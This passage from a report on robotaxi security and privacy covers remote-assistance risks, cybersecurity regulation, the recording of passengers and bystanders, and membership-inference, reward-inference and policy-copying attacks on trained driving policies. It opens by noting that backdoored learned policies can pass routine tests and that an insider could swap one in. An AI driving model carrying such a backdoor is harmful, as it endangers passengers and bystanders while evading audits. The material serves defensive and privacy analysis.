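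Attacks on the learned policy have some advantages over conventional intrusions. A backdoor in the policy can survive an audit that would catch an intruder, and an attacker who misleads the policy by driving oddly near the fleet's cars needs no access to its systems. An insider could combine both kinds of attack by using stolen credentials to replace the policy with a backdoored one that passes every routine test. Operators should still secure their servers, update service and staff accounts before working on the policy's robustness to small changes in its input.

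### Remote assistance from abroad

The remote-assistance centre is one of those targets. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Senator Ed Markey argued that Waymo's use of remote staff in the Philippines was a risk to safety and cybersecurity. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some staff worked there but said they give the cars guidance and do not drive them.

Waymo's reply answers part of the concern, because an intruder at a remote desk can't simply steer a car into a wall if the car can reject advice. But the car asks for advice when it is unsure and its own judgment is weakest, so a wrong answer could still send it into a closed lane or leave it in the way of an ambulance. An intruder could also leave requests unanswered, with the same result as the backlog in San Francisco.

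The country where staff work seems to matter less than what their accounts allow. An account that can redirect a whole city's fleet needs much stronger protection than one that can answer only one car's question at a time, because an attacker could do more with it. Employing staff abroad does add a longer network path and another legal system, which may make it harder to investigate a corrupt employee or contractor.

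### What the rules require

Vehicle cybersecurity rules mostly cover companies' processes and suppliers. UN Regulation 155, which the European Union has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024, requires a carmaker to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. Its list of threats includes attacks on servers, messages and update procedures. UN Regulation 156 requires a controlled system for software updates, with records of which version each vehicle has. The United States does not apply either regulation.

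| Rule | What it controls | What it means for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | The carmaker's management of cyber risks | Covers theft or alteration of the software, with no test of how the policy behaves under attack |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates | Treats a new policy like any other new software |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Suppliers linked to China or Russia | Bars some driving software because of where it comes from |
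| Chinese standards on cybersecurity and updates, in force since January 2026 | Much the same matters as the two UN regulations | Similar to the UN regulations |
| Chinese standard GB 44721—2026, from July 2027 | The safety of automated driving | Tests how the whole system drives, learned or not |
| California's permits | Whether and where a driverless fleet may operate | Can restrict the whole fleet after incidents |

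The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bans the sale of passenger cars with certain connectivity or automated-driving software from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban extends to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. The rule would stop these suppliers from planting a backdoor, but it doesn't address backdoors from a domestic contractor or a poisoned public dataset.

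China's new standard comes closest to addressing the failures described above. The government approved it on 30 July 2026, according to *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) from the regional Chinese news site 内蒙古新闻网. An automated system will have to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, and outside laboratories will test it in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. Baidu's driving subsidiary helped draft the text, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026).

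According to 凤凰网, the June draft also required a car to cope on its own when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. That would directly address the suspected cause in Wuhan, and it would also have helped in San Francisco, where cars waited for answers that came late. The United Nations approved a global regulation on automated driving in June 2026, and the Chinese ministry behind the new standard says the two are consistent in their core requirements.

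California relies more on its power to intervene. Its permit rules have required companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for detecting and resisting cyberattacks. A state law, AB 1777, sets out how fleets must respond when emergency services close off an area. The closure messages are another channel that can move many cars at once, so they need strong authentication. In November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from motorways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then stopped motorway trips in every market.

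As far as their published requirements show, none of these rules includes a test designed for learned controllers. A developer can comply with them without training attackers against its policy, tracing the origin of its rewards and simulators, or searching for backdoors. The Chinese driving tests could expose a policy that drives badly in general, but they are unlikely to trigger a backdoor.

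## What the cars record about passengers and bystanders

The records a robotaxi fleet keeps can harm people even if no car crashes and no one attacks the system. The cars have to film the street to drive. The operator also knows who ordered each ride, where they went and often what they did during it. Passengers accept terms before they get in, but the cars film bystanders without their agreement, and most bystanders won't notice.

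### From the sensors to the operator

According to Waymo's privacy policy, updated on 25 August (Waymo, 2026), its cars film the cabin during trips but record sound there only during a call to rider support or when the rider turns on the microphones. Cameras, lidar and radar cover the street, and outside microphones listen for sirens, with safeguards meant to limit the capture of voices. Waymo also collects the rider's name, payment details, routes and phone location through their account. It uses these to work out which places the rider visits often, and may use that to suggest destinations or choose advertisements.

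Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* is clearer about what leaves the car. By default, the car processes its outside video on board, but it can send Tesla two kinds of recording. After a collision or an emergency stop, it sends a clip of up to 30 seconds, linked to the rider's account. It can also send "fleet learning" video, which Tesla uses to train its software to recognise lane lines, signs and traffic lights. Tesla calls this video anonymous because it has no link to the rider's account, but it can still show pedestrians, whose privacy isn't protected by removing that link.

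The robotaxi developer Motional has the broadest audio collection policy. Under its *Vehicle User Privacy* (2024), it may collect audio of conversations close to the car as well as inside it.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Motional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin video | During trips | Off until needed, with exceptions | Yes, with no stated limit on when |
| Cabin sound | Support calls, or when the rider turns it on | Sent during support calls and safety events | May include conversations |
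| Outside recordings | Used for driving, maps, testing and improvement | Processed on board, apart from safety and fleet-learning clips | Used for driving, safety, product development and legal purposes |
| How long recordings last | No fixed period | No fixed period | No fixed period |

Tesla's default has exceptions. The cabin camera can check during a ride whether the seats are occupied, and afterwards whether the car is clean. Tesla also collects cabin video and sound analytics by default from riders in its invitation-only early-access programme. A coloured light on the touchscreen shows when the camera or microphone is on. Riders who choose to share sound data with Tesla are responsible for getting the consent of everyone else in the car, so guests depend on the account holder to ask them.

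People outside the company may also see the records. If an employer pays for a ride, Waymo may tell it who the rider was and where the trip started and ended. A parent who manages a teenager's account can follow the trip live. Advertising partners can receive online identifiers, but riders can opt out. According to the policy, these partners do not receive cabin video. If someone buys the company, the records can go to the new owner.

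### Faces in the training data

Engineers can use outside recordings for training in two main ways. They can label the images to train perception software to recognise pedestrians, or convert a scene into a simulation for training a new driving policy. Waymo's policy covers using camera and microphone data to make maps and to test and improve its cars.

Uber uses cameras on ordinary cars to collect street video for its self-driving partners, as its *Responsibly collecting roadway data* explains. It does not blur faces in the training data because, it says, perception models can use eye contact or a quick turn of the head to predict whether someone is about to step into the road, as human drivers do. Uber encrypts the recordings, limits access to them and forbids its partners by contract to identify anyone.

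The safety argument is plausible, and a car that misreads a pedestrian does more harm than one that films them. But it justifies keeping only faces, while Uber's recordings also include the time and place. A model can learn to recognize a head turn without data showing that it happened outside a particular clinic at 9.10 on a Tuesday. Removing exact times and places from training clips would probably reduce accuracy only slightly.

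Companies can also train models on cabin video. Gizmodo reported on a leaked draft of a Waymo settings page that would let riders opt out of having their personal information, including cabin video tied to their identity, used to train generative AI. Waymo said the text was a placeholder, but confirmed that it trains models on rider data for purposes such as safety, finding lost items and checking that riders follow the rules. It said the planned feature would let riders opt out.

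### When the company calls the police

In July 2026, two 15-year-olds drank alcohol and fired toy guns from a Waymo car in San Mateo, California, according to police. NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* reports that Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the car and called the police. Officers had a report of a firearm shot from a moving vehicle, so they treated it as a high-risk stop. They released the teenagers to their parents and said any charges would depend on the cabin video.

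In September, Waymo detected a firearm in one of its cars in San Francisco shortly before 4 a.m., pulled the car over and alerted the emergency services, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026). Police found a loaded assault-style rifle and detained two young passengers.

A driver would have seen the rifle, so a car without a driver needs some other form of monitoring. But when that monitoring brings armed officers to a car with toy guns, it endangers the passengers. Waymo did not answer NPR's questions about San Mateo, so riders don't know what sets off an alarm or whether a person checks the video before the company calls the police.

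Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the University of Toronto, compared the cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror in comments to NPR. The comparison supports some supervision, but a driver's glances leave no recording that a company can search or a court can demand. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT accepts that carriers may have duties to report or protect, but worries that they could use those duties as a pretext to collect identifiable data for unspecified purposes.

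### When the police come to the company

Police also want video of the street. In 2025 the Los Angeles police published a clip from a Waymo car on YouTube to help find a driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* adds that police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, had served warrants for Waymo video by 2023. The victim of a hit-and-run benefits from this, but anyone else in a published clip loses some privacy.

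In January 2026 a burglar took a Waymo to a San Francisco yoga studio, and the car waited and then drove him away. Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi* quotes the San Francisco Chronicle's report on the investigation. When police served a warrant in April, Waymo no longer had the cabin video, and faces in the outside video were blurred. The Waymo account details didn't lead police to the burglar either. Waymo doesn't publish how long it keeps recordings, but this case gives rare outside evidence that it kept one cabin video for less than about four months.

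Waymo also turns down informal requests. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) found that 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes reported to police around Phoenix between September 2020 and December 2024 were hit-and-runs. In several, officers asked repeatedly for video and never received it. In a 2023 crash, one of the two passengers photographed the fleeing car's number plate, but the case still went inactive. Waymo told the outlet that it generally requires a warrant or court order. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has since said much the same, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026).

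The rule protects people best when the police approach the company first. In San Mateo and San Francisco, the company approached the police, and its privacy policy allows it to disclose personal information without a warrant to protect safety or deal with illegal activity. Tesla's notice goes further by allowing disclosure to stop activity that Tesla, in its sole discretion, considers illegal or "unethical".

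How often governments obtain robotaxi data is unknown. Google reported nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025, and disclosed some information in over 80 percent of them. According to NPR, that total covers all of Google's platforms, including Waymo. Waymo's share can't be determined from it. During protests in Los Angeles that year, demonstrators vandalised Waymo cars, apparently out of anger that police could use the video, though there is no evidence that police did.

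A workable compromise would be to delete recordings quickly, preserve a particular one as soon as the police ask, and release it only on a warrant. Police investigating the San Francisco burglary might then have obtained the cabin video, provided they asked for it in January and not in April.

### What a fleet adds to one camera

Unlike a fixed camera, which records one place all the time, a fleet records most places in a city some of the time, and one company holds all the recordings. Researchers have studied how much of a city a fleet covers, but for other reasons, such as measuring air quality from taxis.

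In *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets* (2018), O'Keeffe and colleagues modelled taxis that spread through a city's streets and calculated the share they would scan in a day. *RoboSense* (2026) applies the model, published in its final form in 2019, to robotaxis. The expected share of street segments that a fleet covers is:

C = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^(B·V) ]

N is the number of segments, V the number of cars and B the average number of segments each car drives in the period. The popularity pᵢ is segment i's share of all the fleet's passes, so (1 − pᵢ)^(B·V) is the chance that no car passes the segment.

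Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars when it recalled them in November. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo runs its driverless service in 15 metropolitan areas, an average of about 300 cars each. Suppose, using figures that are not Waymo's, that an area has 30,000 street segments, each 200 m long, and that each car drives 1,000 of them a day.

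| Street | Passes a day | Chance of a pass on a given day | Chance of a pass in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| One tenth as popular | 1 | 63% | 99.9% |
| One hundredth as popular | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |

Thirty cars, a tenth of the fleet, would still pass the average street on 63 percent of days. Ordinary taxis can also cover much of a city. *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) cites research in which about 500 taxis covered some 90 percent of San Francisco's road segments. In Porto, 100 taxis covered much of the city at certain times but returned too rarely for some uses. The survey also notes that taxis may never scan some unpopular streets. Operators can change that by routing cars differently, since coverage in *RoboSense* depends on both routing strategy and fleet size.

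A fleet can record a street more easily than it can follow a person, who has to be there when a car passes. Someone who walks to work and back along average streets, 15 minutes each way, is on the route for half an hour a day. Fleet cars pass an average street ten times a day, or about 0.4 times an hour, so they would film this person about four times in a month of 20 working days. On streets five times as popular, they would film the person about 21 times a month, or roughly once every working day. A car parked on an average street for 12 hours each night would appear in their recordings about five times a night. Parked cars are therefore much easier to follow than pedestrians, and their location usually reveals a home address.

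Four sightings a month amount to surveillance only if someone links them, by a face, a number plate or a routine. No one has shown that an operator does this. Waymo's *Cameras inside the car* says the company's systems are not designed to identify individuals from outside video, and Uber makes a similar promise. But a new owner, a thief or a police force with a broad warrant could later use the archive to link sightings. Blurring removes the easiest links, but someone who leaves the same front door at 7.40 every morning is recognisable without a face, and lidar would record that routine too. Uber says its lidar and radar data cannot identify anyone, which is fair for a single scan but less certain for months of scans with times and places attached.

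A passenger's account already lists the time, pickup address and drop-off address of each trip, so no one needs to reconstruct the passenger's movements. A few weeks of commuting trips reveal where the passenger lives and works.

### What the law gives each group

European, Californian and Chinese law all cover bystanders, but in different ways. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK keeps in its own version, protects any identifiable person, customer or not. It requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. For passengers, Waymo relies on the ride contract, and on consent for microphone recordings used to deal with safety and misconduct. For filming the street, it relies on "legitimate interest", which requires it to weigh its interest against those of the people it films. Waymo makes this judgment itself, but a bystander can object and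 a regulator can overrule it.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines "consumer" to include any resident of the state, so its rights extend to pedestrians who live there. Residents can find out what data a company holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, and opt out of its sale. The company doesn't need to establish a legal basis before recording them, as it would in Europe.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives individuals rights to see, copy, correct and delete their data. Under vehicle data rules from the same year, if driving safety requires a car to film bystanders who cannot be asked for consent, the company must anonymise the images before they leave the car, for instance by removing identifiable people or obscuring their faces.

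| | Passengers | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK | Contract or consent for some uses, legitimate interest for others; access, deletion, objection | No consent; access, deletion and objection, if the company can find them |
| California | Notice; access, correction, deletion, opt-out from sale | Much the same rights, but a company must verify the request |
| China | Consent or another legal ground; access and deletion; a recommended default of no collection in the cabin | Anonymised images outside the car where consent is impossible |

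The Chinese rule suits bystanders best because it applies even if they don't know a car filmed them. But it restricts what companies upload more than what the state can demand, and Chinese authorities have wide powers to require data. The GDPR gives bystanders more control in principle, but they have to start the process themselves.

### Deletion for someone who walked past

A moving car has to carry its own privacy notice, whereas a fixed camera can have a sign beside it. In Europe, Waymo puts links to its privacy policy on its vehicles, but a pedestrian would have to spot the link as the car went by. The cars that film for Uber are ordinary vehicles with cameras attached, and many people would not recognise them as filming. Rivian's *Autonomy Vehicle Public Filming Data Privacy Notice* covers pedestrians and drivers filmed by the company's own test vehicles, but not images from customers'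 cars.

A UK resident who walks past a Waymo in London can use an online form to ask the company to delete the video. The request has to include the location, date and time, which Waymo says must be precise. If the person asks to see the video first, Waymo sends about 30 seconds of it, blurred. Waymo's *Exercising your privacy rights* gives a wait of up to 30 days, or longer in some cases.

That page offers a separate form for outside-camera images only to UK residents. People without an account can use a general form if they live elsewhere in Europe, or send an email if they live in California. Motional also takes requests from Californians by email. It promises an answer within 45 days, or 90 with an extension, and may ask for a declaration of identity under penalty of perjury.

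Proof of identity doesn't help much here, because it shows who is asking but not which person in the video they are. Uber may also ask for a description of the person. To have a few seconds of video deleted, a bystander may have to give the company a name, a reply address, a description and a record of their movements. The GDPR also excuses a company from most of these duties if it can't identify the person from the data it holds, so blurring, which protects people, also makes their requests harder to fulfil.

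In the estimate above, the commuter appears in the fleet's video about four times a month. Few people would notice all four cars, let alone write down the times. Automatic deletion and blurring on board the car therefore protect bystanders more than a right to make requests about the video. Deleting the video may not undo what a model has already learned from it.

### Theft and eavesdropping

These notices don't bind someone who hacks a car or its operator's servers. In 2026 researchers from PCA Cyber Security hacked a Volkswagen ID.4, an ordinary electric car, in a demonstration for The Times. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat* describes how they got in through a flaw in the car's Bluetooth software, found that an administrator account had no password, and used two more flaws to get further into the car's systems. They recorded a conversation between the driver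 and a passenger through the emergency-call microphone, tracked the car as it moved, and read the messages and contacts on a connected phone.

The attacker must be within Bluetooth range, perhaps in a car driving nearby, and must trick someone into accepting the connection. Volkswagen said that its customers' safety was never at risk, but that doesn't address the privacy problem. The company took 18 months to start issuing updates for hundreds of thousands of cars.

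Nobody has reported the same attack on a robotaxi, but robotaxis also have cabin microphones for contacting support. If only the car's software controls the microphone, an intruder who controls that software can turn it on, and perhaps keep the indicator light off. A physical switch that cuts the microphone's power would prevent this, though it might leave a passenger unable to call for help after a crash.

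The operator's server is a bigger target than any one car. The flaws that Sam Curry and others found at Kia and Subaru exposed large numbers of cars, and a similar flaw at a robotaxi operator could reveal where passengers are and where they have been. A stalker would need only one person's trip history. Bystanders would be exposed mainly through stored video, and how much of it a thief could take depends on how long the operator keeps it.

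### Risks that remain whatever drives the car

Nearly all of this would be the same if engineers had written the driving software by hand, because cabin cameras, trip records, police warrants and stolen passwords don't depend on multi-agent reinforcement learning. A human-driven taxi with an app and a dashboard camera creates many of the same records, though a fleet of human-driven taxis usually records less, and different drivers or firms may hold the recordings.

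Training by self-play needs little or no recorded human driving, so a developer who used it would have less reason to store recordings of months of other people's journeys. But the car's perception software still has to learn what people look like, usually from real images.

Learned dispatch, by contrast, gives the operator a reason to keep trip histories because it relies on past bookings. District totals would be enough for the forecasts, so the operator could delete names and exact addresses and lose little.

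## What a trained policy reveals

A trained driving policy consists of neural network weights and contains no video or list of trips. But training fitted those weights to particular roads, journeys and rewards, and someone who can feed the policy observations and watch its actions may be able to infer some of them. Researchers have demonstrated four versions of this attack, mostly on simulated robots and small grid worlds.

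The attacker in these studies usually has black-box access and can query the policy with any observation. That is realistic for someone with a copy of the software, but a stranger beside the road would have to stage a traffic scene for each query.

### Recovering the training environment

In *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019), Pan, Wang and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid of obstacles, then removed the obstacles. The agent kept to its old path because it had memorised a route through one map and had not learned to navigate.

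Their attack exploits this. The attacker doesn't know the map but can query the policy at every position. A program invents maps, trains an agent on each, and scores each map T by:

Score(T) = Σₛ Δ( π_target(s), π_T(s) )

Here s ranges over the positions, π_target is the policy under attack, π_T is the policy learned on the invented map, and Δ is 1 if the two policies agree at s and 0 otherwise. The program keeps the best maps, splices pairs of them together, flips a few cells at random and repeats.

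On 20 floor plans of 7 × 7 cells, the attack recovered 95.83 percent of the map, or all but about two cells, from agents that output a probability for every action. It recovered 89.55 percent from agents that output only their chosen action. Random guessing for a similar length of time recovered 69 and 61 percent, respectively, partly because the attacker knew the outer walls, the goal, the reward and that walls are one cell thick.

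They also attacked a driving policy in the racing simulator TORCS. They trained policies on five road surfaces, from very slippery to very rough, drove each policy on all five, and fitted a classifier to the pattern of rewards. Given a new policy, the classifier identified its training surface 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

Road friction is not personal information and most road layouts are public, so the attack would matter more if a developer trained on a private site, such as a customer's depot. Pan and colleagues argue that policies able to cope with many environments should leak less, because they have no single map to memorise. They did not test this, but if they are right, it would favour highly randomised training like Gigaflow's.

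### Was this trip in the training data?

In *membership inference*, an attacker who already holds a record, such as one car's journey, tries to find out whether a developer trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) tests this attack on policies trained on stored records.

The attacker first trains a substitute policy on their own trajectories, so they know which ones it learned from. They pair each trajectory with one that the policy produces from the same starting point, keep only the actions, and train a classifier to recognise the pairs in which the policy learned from the original trajectory. They then use the classifier on the target policy.

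The tests used three simulated robots and no cars. The table gives the average accuracy, where guessing would get about 50 percent.

| Robot | One trajectory of 10 steps | One trajectory, best length | Group of 50, best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67% | 84% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 55% | 81% | 96% |
| Ant | 62% | 79% | 98% |

The paper's abstract gives accuracy above 84 percent for single trajectories and 97 percent for groups, but those figures are close to the best results, and only the hopper reached 84 percent. The group results matter because a regular rider contributes many trips. However, with five or fewer trajectories from the hopper, the group classifier did worse than the single-trajectory classifier.

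More recent work has attacked *vision-language-action models*, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained such models on half of a set of robot demonstrations and held back the other half. Their simplest attack shows the model a recorded scene and compares its action, â, with the recorded one, a:

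score = −Σ | â − a |

A score near zero suggests that the model was trained on that moment. For example, if a person braked at 2.0 m/s² in some scene, a model that also brakes at 2.0 m/s² is more likely to have been trained on that scene than one that brakes at 2.6 m/s².

The attack's success is measured by AUC, the chance that a random training example scores higher than a random example from outside the training set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against a model called OpenVLA, the attack averaged 0.92 on single moments. On whole demonstrations, an attack that measured how smoothly the model's actions changed from step to step reached 0.999, without any knowledge of the recorded actions. These models were trained with many passes over small datasets, which encourages memorisation. A policy trained on millions of kilometres would probably retain less of any one trip.

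### What a positive result is worth

How far to trust a positive result depends on the share of tested trips that were in the training data, as well as on the attack's accuracy. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 trips, of which 100 were in the training data, with an attack that is right 84 percent of the time whether or not a trip was in the data. The attack correctly flags 84 of the 100 trips, but it also wrongly flags 16 percent of the other 9,900, or 1,584 trips. Only about 5 percent of the flagged trips were in the training data.

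The table repeats the calculation for stronger attacks. Its last two rows use the average rates that Peng, Li and colleagues measured on OpenVLA when they set the threshold to allow 1 percent or 0.1 percent false positives.

| Attack | Members flagged, of 100 | Non-members flagged, of 9,900 | Positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 84% of the time | 84 | 1,584 | 5% |
| Right 97% of the time | 97 | 297 | 25% |
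| 1% false positives | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| 0.1% false positives | 58 | 10 | 85% |

The attack that detects the fewest members has the most reliable positive results. The 97 percent figure is for groups, so the candidates in that row would be 10,000 people with 50 trips each.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 percent. If the attacker starts with a 50 percent probability for one person, such as a daily rider, a positive result from the 84 percent attack is correct 84 percent of the time. A weak attack can therefore help confirm a suspicion about one person, even though it is poor at screening a whole city.

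### Why some models leak and others don't

In *ORL-AUDITOR* (NDSS security symposium, 2024), Du, Chen and colleagues split datasets from simulated control tasks in two and trained policies on each half. An earlier type of membership attack on reinforcement learning then got only 45 to 48 percent of new cases right, no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the halves were so alike that the policies behaved the same. Someone trying to pick out one robotaxi trip among thousands of similar ones would face much the same difficulty.

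In *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked models that generate artificial human journeys, using full access to the weights. Against two models trained on taxi trips in Chengdu, the attacks did no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.49. Against a third, trained on a different set of people's movements, the AUC was 0.70, so artificial journeys are not automatically private. They tried only one kind of attack on each model, and a better one might succeed against the taxi models. Even a fragment of someone's movements could be enough to identify them, since earlier research found that four points in place and time single out 95 percent of people.

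Adversarial training, the main defence against false sensor readings, may make a trained policy reveal more about its training data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of security research, reports that models trained this way are particularly vulnerable to membership inference, and that they leak more as they become more robust. If the same holds for driving policies, a developer who uses adversarial training to protect passengers from crashes would expose more about the people in the training data.

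Membership inference can also help people whose trips were recorded. Someone who asked an operator to delete their trips might want to know whether the next policy was still trained on them. Du and colleagues built their tool for a similar purpose, to catch companies that train on data without permission. The auditor trains a critic and 15 policies on the disputed dataset, then checks whether the critic predicts similar rewards for the suspect policy's actions and for those of the 15 policies.

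The tool's reported accuracy is over 95 percent, with a false positive rate under 2.88 percent, but the default version had a rate of about 12 percent for one robot and training method. The innocent policies in these tests had learned from entirely different datasets, so the results don't show that the tool could detect one rider's trips within a fleet's records. The tool needs query access to the policy, which a regulator could obtain more easily than a rider.

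### Working out the reward

In the third attack, the attacker uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a policy's developers rewarded from how the policy behaves. The technique searches for a reward function under which the policy's choices would be better than the alternatives.

The reward from the Tartu simulator gives an idea of how it works. A car there earns 0.25 for a waypoint and loses 3.5 × C for a collision at 25 m/s. Suppose an attacker learns that the car accepts a manoeuvre that gains one waypoint at a 10 percent risk of collision, but refuses the same gain at 20 percent. If nothing else is at stake, C must satisfy:

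0.10 × 3.5 × C < 0.25 < 0.20 × 3.5 × C

So C lies between about 0.36 and 0.71. More choices would narrow the range, although many different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

For a fleet, the reconstructed reward weights mostly reveal the company's decision about how much collision risk to accept for faster progress. Bystanders might benefit if that became public. If a car adapts its reward to its owner, the weights would reveal that person's taste for speed and tolerance of risk.

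### Copying the policy

Demontis and colleagues list copying a policy as the only privacy attack on reinforcement learning, although Pan and colleagues and Gomrokchi and colleagues had already described others. In the attack they cite, the attacker watches the victim's actions, identifies the family of training algorithm, and trains an imitator. The attack achieved both *accuracy*, meaning the copy performs as well as the original, and *fidelity*, meaning it behaves the same way even when the original errs.

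The company bears the direct loss from a copied policy. Passengers and bystanders are at risk because an attacker can query the copy endlessly without the operator noticing, either to look for training data or to practise driving in ways that make the original crash. A high-fidelity copy might also reproduce what the original memorised, though the cited attack did not measure that.

Someone trying to copy a robotaxi's driving policy by watching it on the road would have to learn from incomplete records. A driver following the car can see when it brakes, but not everything its sensors detected at that moment.

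### What could be personal in a driving policy

The driving policy is unlikely to learn a rider's regular route, because the navigation system supplies the destination and the policy needs only the lanes and vehicles nearby. A learned dispatch policy is more likely to reveal a rider's habits. If one person on a quiet estate books a car at 5 a.m. every weekday, the dispatch policy may learn to send one there at 4.50, and anyone who can query it could then discover the habit without already having a trip record to test. In larger districts, other people's bookings would hide the pattern.

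A trained policy may reveal individuals' driving styles when few people supply the data. Cornelisse and colleagues' anchor policy learned from only 30 minutes of human driving, so each driver could have noticeably influenced it.

A policy is most likely to memorise rare incidents. Bouras and colleagues note that models can retain unusual examples early in training, even when they show no sign of overfitting. Developers also have reason to replay a near miss many times. It may involve a pedestrian or cyclist whom a news report could identify. An attacker would still need to reconstruct the scene closely enough to test whether the company had trained on it, and would learn nothing else from the test.

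The choice of training method largely determines which of these risks exist.

| Training | Human trajectories involved | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play on synthetic maps, as in Gigaflow | None | Rewards, simulator settings |
| Self-play on real road geometry, as in TerraZero | No human demonstrations | Rewards, choice of streets |
| Self-play anchored to people, as by Cornelisse and colleagues | A small sample | A few drivers' styles |
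| Offline reinforcement learning on fleet records | All of them | Routes, styles, incidents |

Bystanders' movements can still shape self-play training when simulated pedestrians replay recorded paths, as they did in Chang and colleagues' work, even though the cars do not imitate those pedestrians. Traces of faces and bodies would be in the car's perception network, not in its driving policy.

None of these experiments attacked several driving agents trained together. Multi-agent training would probably change what attackers target more than how they attack. If the fleet shares a policy, the software from one stolen car contains any information the policy retained from the whole fleet's training. A developer who keeps the critic after centralised training should protect it as carefully as the policy.

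### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about a single record, whichever attack they use. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

The privacy loss, ε, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. With ε = 0.1 the probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 1.11, with ε = 1 by up to 2.7, and with ε = 10 by up to 22,026.

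This limits membership inference. If δ is zero, seeing the policy can multiply the odds that a trip was in the training data by at most e^ε. In the example with 1 percent of trips in training, a positive result would be correct at most 2.7 percent of the time with ε = 1. With ε = 10 the limit is 99.6 percent, which gives almost no protection. The 84 percent attack multiplies the odds by 84/16 = 5.25, so any ε below about 1.66 rules it out.

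The usual way to protect the privacy of training data in reinforcement learning is to cap how much each training example can change the weights and add random noise to every update. Stronger protection requires more noise, which makes the policy worse. Other methods add noise to the estimates of future reward.

Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested whether such methods hide the reward. They trained agents with eight private algorithms on 24 small grid worlds, at values of ε from 0.1 to 10 and with no privacy, then reconstructed the rewards. The reconstruction error did not depend on ε, and in some grids the reconstruction clearly showed the obstacles. They conclude that a private policy can still expose its reward.

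The conclusion is plausible, because a policy that reliably reaches its goal shows roughly where the goal is. Their definition also hides only small changes to the reward, not the whole reward. But the reconstruction error may have stayed flat partly because the attack was weak. At ε = 0.1, the noise for most of the algorithms was about 94,000 times the maximum contribution of one example. A network trained with that much noise can hardly have learned the reward, yet the reconstruction was about as far off as it was without noise.

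The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Bouras and colleagues distinguish protection for a single location, a window of locations, a whole trip, and everything one user contributed. If an operator protects each trip with ε = 0.1, the guarantee for a rider with 50 trips weakens to ε = 5, and the ceiling in the example rises from 1.1 to 60 percent. Protecting everything a user contributed as one record avoids this but reduces accuracy more.

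Differential privacy doesn't stop someone from copying the policy or inferring facts about the dataset as a whole, such as which neighbourhoods supplied most of it. A survey by Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) also lists encryption and federated learning as defences. Encryption protects records in storage and transit, and federated learning keeps them on the car, but neither by itself limits what the finished policy reveals.

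Bystanders are harder to protect than riders. An operator can group a rider's trips by account and protect them together. To do the same for a pedestrian who appears in 50 recordings, it would first have to recognise that all 50 show the same person.

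## What cooperating cars reveal to each other and to eavesdroppers

Someone may be able to learn about a car's passengers without the operator's records or a copy of the car's learned policy. A cooperating car broadcasts its position several times a second, sends its neighbours what its sensors detect, and moves in ways that depend on where its passengers are going. Some of this exposure would exist without cooperating robotaxis or learned policies, because standards already define the basic position messages for ordinary connected cars.

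### Names that change during a trip

*Improving unlinkability in C-ITS* (2023) points out that standards require cars to sign their basic V2X messages but not to encrypt them. Anyone with a suitable radio can therefore read these messages, which can include the car's size. If a car always signed with the same certificate, a listener could recognise it everywhere, as if by its number plate.

Cars therefore carry a stock of *pseudonyms*, temporary certificates that don't reveal the owner, and switch between them. The car's network addresses change with each switch, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), because an unchanged address would link the old pseudonym to the new one.

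*How well can your car be tracked* (Escher, Sontowski and colleagues) describes the schedule recommended in the EU's 2017 security policy. A car changes its pseudonym when it sets off after at least ten minutes parked, and again after a random distance of 0.8 to 1.5 km. The third change comes after at least another 800 m plus two to six minutes of driving. Later changes are 10 to 35 km apart. In a city, 800 m is well beyond radio range, so one listener should not hear two changes on the same trip.

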